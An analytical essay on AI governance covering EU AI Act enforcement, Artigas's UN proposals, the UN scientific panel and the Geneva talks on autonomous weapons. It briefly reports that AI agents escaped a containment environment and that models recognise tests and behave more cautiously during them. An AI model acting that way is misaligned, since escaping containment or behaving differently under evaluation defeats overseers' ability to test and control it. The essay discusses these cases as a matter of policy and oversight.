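*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the Commission faced criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In 2025 the Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125, many of whom worked on tasks other than safety, such as research and industrial policy.

The office's defenders can reply that it does not have to repeat the developers' work, because it can demand to see that work and fine a company that misleads it. The office also has outside help. Mätzler mentions a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a lead scientific adviser. An employee who sends in the right document may save inspectors months of work. The Act's panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to a dangerous model.

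That reply works only if somebody can check what the companies declare. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model reported 4 trillion training tokens instead of 15 trillion. The calculated total would fall to 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold, and the office would need its own experts to notice. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify their computing use and test results. According to Bot Mutiny, the Act's scientists have also warned Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported.

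Critics also complain that the rules hold back European firms. Artigas usually answers that the law creates certainty and trust. In Santander, however, she said that only 15% of European companies used AI, compared with 55% of American industry and 77% of Chinese industry, according to Newsbook. Those figures are weak evidence either way, because the Act had been in force for only about a month and almost none of its duties applied yet.

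The duties for systemic risk fall on companies that can afford to train a model with 10²⁵ operations, and nearly all of these are American or Chinese. A European maker of recruitment software faces most of its compliance costs under the high-risk rules, which the Omnibus postponed. It may even benefit from the duties on model developers, who must give it information about the model it builds on. The open letter likewise argues that full enforcement would benefit European companies.

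Mistral, the French developer, is the main exception. Safety tests cost a smaller company a larger share of its income, so the complaint has some merit in Mistral's case. Cheaper procedures or public help with testing would be a fair response, but an exemption would not, because a French model that can help someone attack a hospital is as dangerous as an American one.

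## Shared scientific assessment and coordination without a world AI agency

The AI Act does not cover a model that a company trains and uses only in California, and it gives the Kenyan government no way to find out what such a model can do. Artigas proposes a much lighter arrangement globally than the law she negotiated for Europe. She wants all governments to accept a few shared principles and work from the same evidence, but she has opposed a new agency to police them.

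### Competing for markets but not on safety

She set out the argument most fully on Amanpour and Company in September 2024, a day after the United Nations (2024) released her group's final report. She said countries can compete for market share and talent, but "we cannot compete for safety" or for human rights. In her view, countries can have different laws but need to agree, at a minimum, that AI should serve the common good and respect the UN Charter, international law and human rights. She called the scientific panel one of her group's most important recommendations because policymakers need data and scientific evidence to act well.

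"Cannot" here has to mean "must not", because governments do compete at the expense of safety when they care more about being first than being careful. Donald Trump's fear of losing ground to China is one example. A country that holds back alone falls behind and is still exposed to whatever its rivals build, so each government wants some assurance that the others are holding back too, which a shared principle doesn't provide.

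Her minimum also gives governments little guidance. Every UN member has already accepted the Charter, yet governments disagree about what human rights rule out. Artigas herself gave the example of social scoring, which she said Europe bans and other parts of the world widely accept. Nothing in the Charter helps anyone decide how much assistance with a biological weapon is too much for a model to give. Her point about evidence is stronger, because governments can't set a common limit until they agree on how to measure that assistance.

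She also distinguishes between ethics, governance and regulation, which people often confuse. Ethics is about how companies and governments should behave. Governance is the set of instruments that make them behave that way, and regulation is one of those instruments, alongside market incentives, oversight boards and treaties. For example, a developer's promise not to release a model that could help a novice make nerve gas belongs to ethics. An outside tester who checks the model, or an insurer who charges more for untested models, is part of governance, and a law that fines the developer is regulation.

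The distinction lets her defend binding law in Europe and lighter instruments elsewhere without contradicting herself. It also makes her global plan look incomplete, because if governance has to ensure good behaviour, a panel that publishes reports counts as governance only if somebody acts on them.

### The countries outside the room

In the same interview, Hari Sreenivasan cited two figures from the report to her. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles, the Bletchley Declaration and a G7 ministers' statement. Seven countries were party to all of them and 118 to none.

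The 118 countries that joined none of the initiatives are better evidence of exclusion than the seven that joined all of them. Only G7 members could sign the G7's own statement, so seven was the most that could have joined everything. The 118 include 48 of Africa's 54 countries and 44 of the 54 in the UN's Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the group that covers Western Europe and North America. The count left out regional agreements, so some of the 118 may have had AI policies of their own. But they had no part in the initiatives that the countries with most of the developers were signing.

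Artigas argued that these countries need data, computing power and talent as well as representation. She proposed a global fund to which governments and companies could contribute money or resources such as computing time. Her group wanted the fund to pay for shared testing tools and for small and medium-sized models, such as one that trains farmers in their own language. It did not promise poor countries the means to train frontier models, which even rich countries struggle to get.

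The fund also has a political purpose. A government that gets nothing from AI has little reason to help police it, and the advisory body hoped that shared resources would encourage countries with different rules to develop common ones. Menna El-Assady, a computer scientist on the UN scientific panel, makes a similar argument for public digital infrastructure in UN News' *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*. But the fund would do little about the most dangerous models, because the countries it helps are not training them. It is also far from solving the problem it was meant for. In November 2026, participants at a summit in Barbados were still asking governments, businesses and philanthropies for shared regional pools of processors, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

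### Seven proposals and no agency

The fund and the panel were two of the report's seven recommendations.

| Proposal | Main task |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Report every year on what AI can do, its risks and what remains uncertain |
| Policy dialogue | Bring governments and others together twice a year to compare rules and share incidents |
| Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and of standards for testing AI |
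| Capacity development network | Link training centres that offer expertise, computing power and data |
| Global fund | Pay for computing, data and tools in countries that lack them |
| Data framework | Set common principles for the data used to train AI |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support the other six and advise the Secretary-General |

The group also had to consider an international AI agency but did not recommend one. Artigas defended that choice at the Fortune conference in November 2024. Burleigh reported her as saying that the world already had the Geneva Convention for defence and the World Intellectual Property Organization for intellectual property, and that a new body would mean a huge reorganisation.

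People want an agency mainly for the safety of frontier models, so her examples of defence and intellectual property are badly chosen. Artigas herself had told Sreenivasan two months earlier that the world had no multilateral platform for working together on safety. The panel and the dialogue would partly fill that gap, but WIPO would not.

The advisory body gave better reasons, writing that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. These judgements were about 2024, and the body expected that they might change.

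### When a stronger institution might be needed

The report names three developments that could justify a world AI agency. People might be on course to build AI that nobody can control or contain. Developers might deploy systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state. Or AI might show signs of "superintelligence", meaning abilities far beyond those of humans. The group saw no such signs in the systems of 2024.

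The attack on Hugging Face is most relevant to containment. OpenAI's agents escaped an environment meant to contain them, and the report's condition requires only the "prospect" of uncontainable systems, which is easy to meet. But people regained control, and investigators traced the agents to OpenAI, so the condition about untraceable systems was not met. Superintelligence is harder to judge. Yoshua Bengio said at a session in February 2026 that AI surpassed most people on some measures and performed like a six-year-old on others (Digital Watch, *Why science metters in global AI governance*, 2026).

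One of the three conditions therefore arguably holds, though Artigas has not said so in any of her known statements. In September 2026 she accused the industry of having long known its own risks, but she could have meant this as an argument for an agency or simply for enforcing existing laws.

The report does not make any particular body responsible for deciding when a threshold has been crossed. It leaves the decision to governments and suggests that the scientific panel commission research on the question. It also warns that governments may respond too late if they wait for a threat to emerge, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to set up an agency only once the danger has become clear.

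### The panel that governments created

The scientific panel is the clearest success of Artigas's plan. The General Assembly created it by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. António Guterres chose 40 of them, with no more than two from any country, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, and Paraguay voted against the appointments.

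On 3 March the members elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Their expertise roughly matches Artigas's two sets of concerns, since Bengio has warned for years about losing control of AI and Ressa is known for her work on disinformation.

The panel's mandate is close to the 2024 proposal but narrower in places. The panel must report annually and can publish briefs on particular topics when it sees fit, but the advisory body had also wanted quarterly digests on uses of AI for development. The mandate covers only non-military AI. The policy dialogue, now called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva in July 2026 and meets next in New York in 2027, half as often as the advisory body had proposed.

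The panel had less than five months to prepare a report for Geneva, so it produced a preliminary version and postponed its first full report until 2027. In June the co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on the work, as recorded in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing on the Independent* (2026). Seven working groups drafted the text, and most members attended two or three meetings a week. Bengio asked governments to keep funding in-person meetings. UN officials provide support but do not review or approve the findings.

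The panel cannot demand anything from developers. Its job is to gather and analyse existing research, and it may consult outside experts informally. Companies can choose whether to share unpublished results. Artigas wanted transparency about the risks, but the panel can provide it only for risks that others have already disclosed.

### How a finding could reach a regulator

Suppose a developer finds in October 2026 that its new model, like the models in the panel's preliminary report, recognises tests and behaves more cautiously during them. What would have to happen before a regulator acted?

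Unless the developer publishes the result, the panel will learn of the problem only if outside researchers find it in a version they can use, which may be months later.

If the developer does publish, the panel has to agree on what the result means. Ressa told the Assembly that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation, and that the July report was therefore "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A surprising result from one company may get only a cautious sentence. The next full report is due in 2027, and the result may be out of date by then because the developer could have replaced the model. A short brief would be quicker, but Bengio said in February that even scientific papers will always lag behind AI.

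Governments then discuss the report at the Global Dialogue, which cannot make rules. The panel cannot recommend rules either. For example, it can report that models recognise when they are being tested, but it can't recommend that governments require tests the models don't recognise. A government that wants to act still needs a regulator with the power to demand documents and examine the model. The EU has the AI Office, but most of the 118 countries have no similar regulator.

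This long route is hardly necessary in Europe, because developers must already give the AI Office information about their most capable models. The panel is most useful to governments that cannot demand this information. A health ministry in Ghana, for example, could read the finding and refuse to buy the model until the seller shows how it behaves when it does not detect that it is being tested. Regulators could make the panel more useful by passing on what they collect, but the AI Act requires officials to protect developers' trade secrets, so they would need a way to describe a model's dangers without revealing its design.

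### The weapons talks in Geneva

Artigas used autonomous weapons as an example of a problem that existing institutions could handle. She told Sreenivasan that her group wanted a treaty in 2026 to ban the weapons, and that this needed no new instrument because "the Geneva Convention" was the place to discuss it. She probably meant the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members meet in Geneva, rather than the Geneva Conventions, which protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians.

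Those talks ended on 21 November 2026 without a treaty. Governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

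Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal this year. Artigas's hope for 2026 was also not met in the forum, which she had said was already good enough.

A different voting rule might have solved this problem, but a new agency would not have, because the same governments would have had to create it. Supporters of a ban on landmines gave up on this convention in the 1990s and negotiated their own treaty, which most countries joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not. The 100 countries could do the same for autonomous weapons. A separate treaty on frontier models would achieve much less, because without the United States and China it would leave out nearly all the developers.

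### Inspectors or a patchwork

An agency with inspectors would have a way to check how AI models behave, which the panel lacks. Washington and Beijing have little reason to trust each other's claims about this. If both accepted inspectors who could enter data centres and run tests, each could limit its AI development without having to trust the other. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) lists Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman among those who have called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify that countries with access to civilian nuclear technology are not using it for weapons.

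The advisory body doubted the comparison with nuclear weapons. Those weapons are expensive, hard to hide and made from specific materials, much of which states control. None of this is true of AI in general, though it is truer of training a frontier model, which takes a very large data centre full of specialised chips. Inspectors could find such a building, but they would have much more trouble finding a finished model that someone has copied onto a few drives.

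The best reply from Artigas's position is that inspectors need to know what to measure. At an enrichment plant they can measure the amount of uranium and its level of enrichment. Nobody has an equally good measure of how dangerous a model is, and a model that recognises tests could fool an international inspector as easily as its own developer. So the science has to come first, and the panel is already doing it. This is a good argument against creating an agency instead of a panel, but not against having both. The advisory body's own account of the history of chemical weapons runs from the Hague Convention of 1899 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. If agreements on inspection take anything like that long, governments should begin talking before the tests are ready.

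Her objection about duplication has also weakened, because others are building new organisations anyway. According to Görgen's *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI While the Decision Is* (2026), China and 28 other countries created the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. That summer Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set global standards and give access to the technology only to those who followed them. If the UN builds nothing stronger than a panel, countries may end up choosing between organisations led by the US and China.

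Other critics think she wants too much coordination. Kerry and colleagues argue that many overlapping groups can respond to AI faster than a central body, and that if one fails, others can carry on. They add that the deepest cooperation will come from like-minded allies, because the UN has to work with whatever its members have in common. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* treats incompatible national rules as a given and predicts that the important decisions will come from the banks, hospitals and city governments that use AI.

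Artigas can accept much of this, since she never asked for one law for all countries. Countries can reasonably differ on how a bank may use AI to judge borrowers, because each country's mistakes mainly affect its own people. But if a developer in the country with the weakest law releases a model that helps someone make a pathogen, people everywhere have to live with the result. Kerry and colleagues concede that the internet, their model for a network without a centre, needed security added afterwards. Adding security later is reasonable for spam but not for harm that nobody can undo.

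The patchwork also suits the countries already in it. Kerry and colleagues note that internet hubs are concentrated around centres of AI research, whose governments were among the first to act on AI governance. Their chart shows barely any venture investment in African AI companies. Overlapping groups offer little protection to countries outside them. The panel is therefore worth having even if the rules never converge, because it gives every government the same evidence.

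### Guterres asks for oversight

Guterres has now asked for more than Artigas did in 2024. At the summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he called on governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. They could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that they needed common ways to evaluate and verify the risks of frontier systems, and that the companies building these systems must be accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

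His word "verify" implies more than a panel that reads published research, but it does not require a world agency. In aviation, countries agree on safety standards through a UN body, and national authorities apply them. Countries could regulate frontier models the same way, with national regulators running the same tests and accepting each other's results. Artigas should find that easy to support, since she counts both treaties and oversight boards as governance.

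The United States is the main obstacle. In September Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade Washington to let outsiders check the results.
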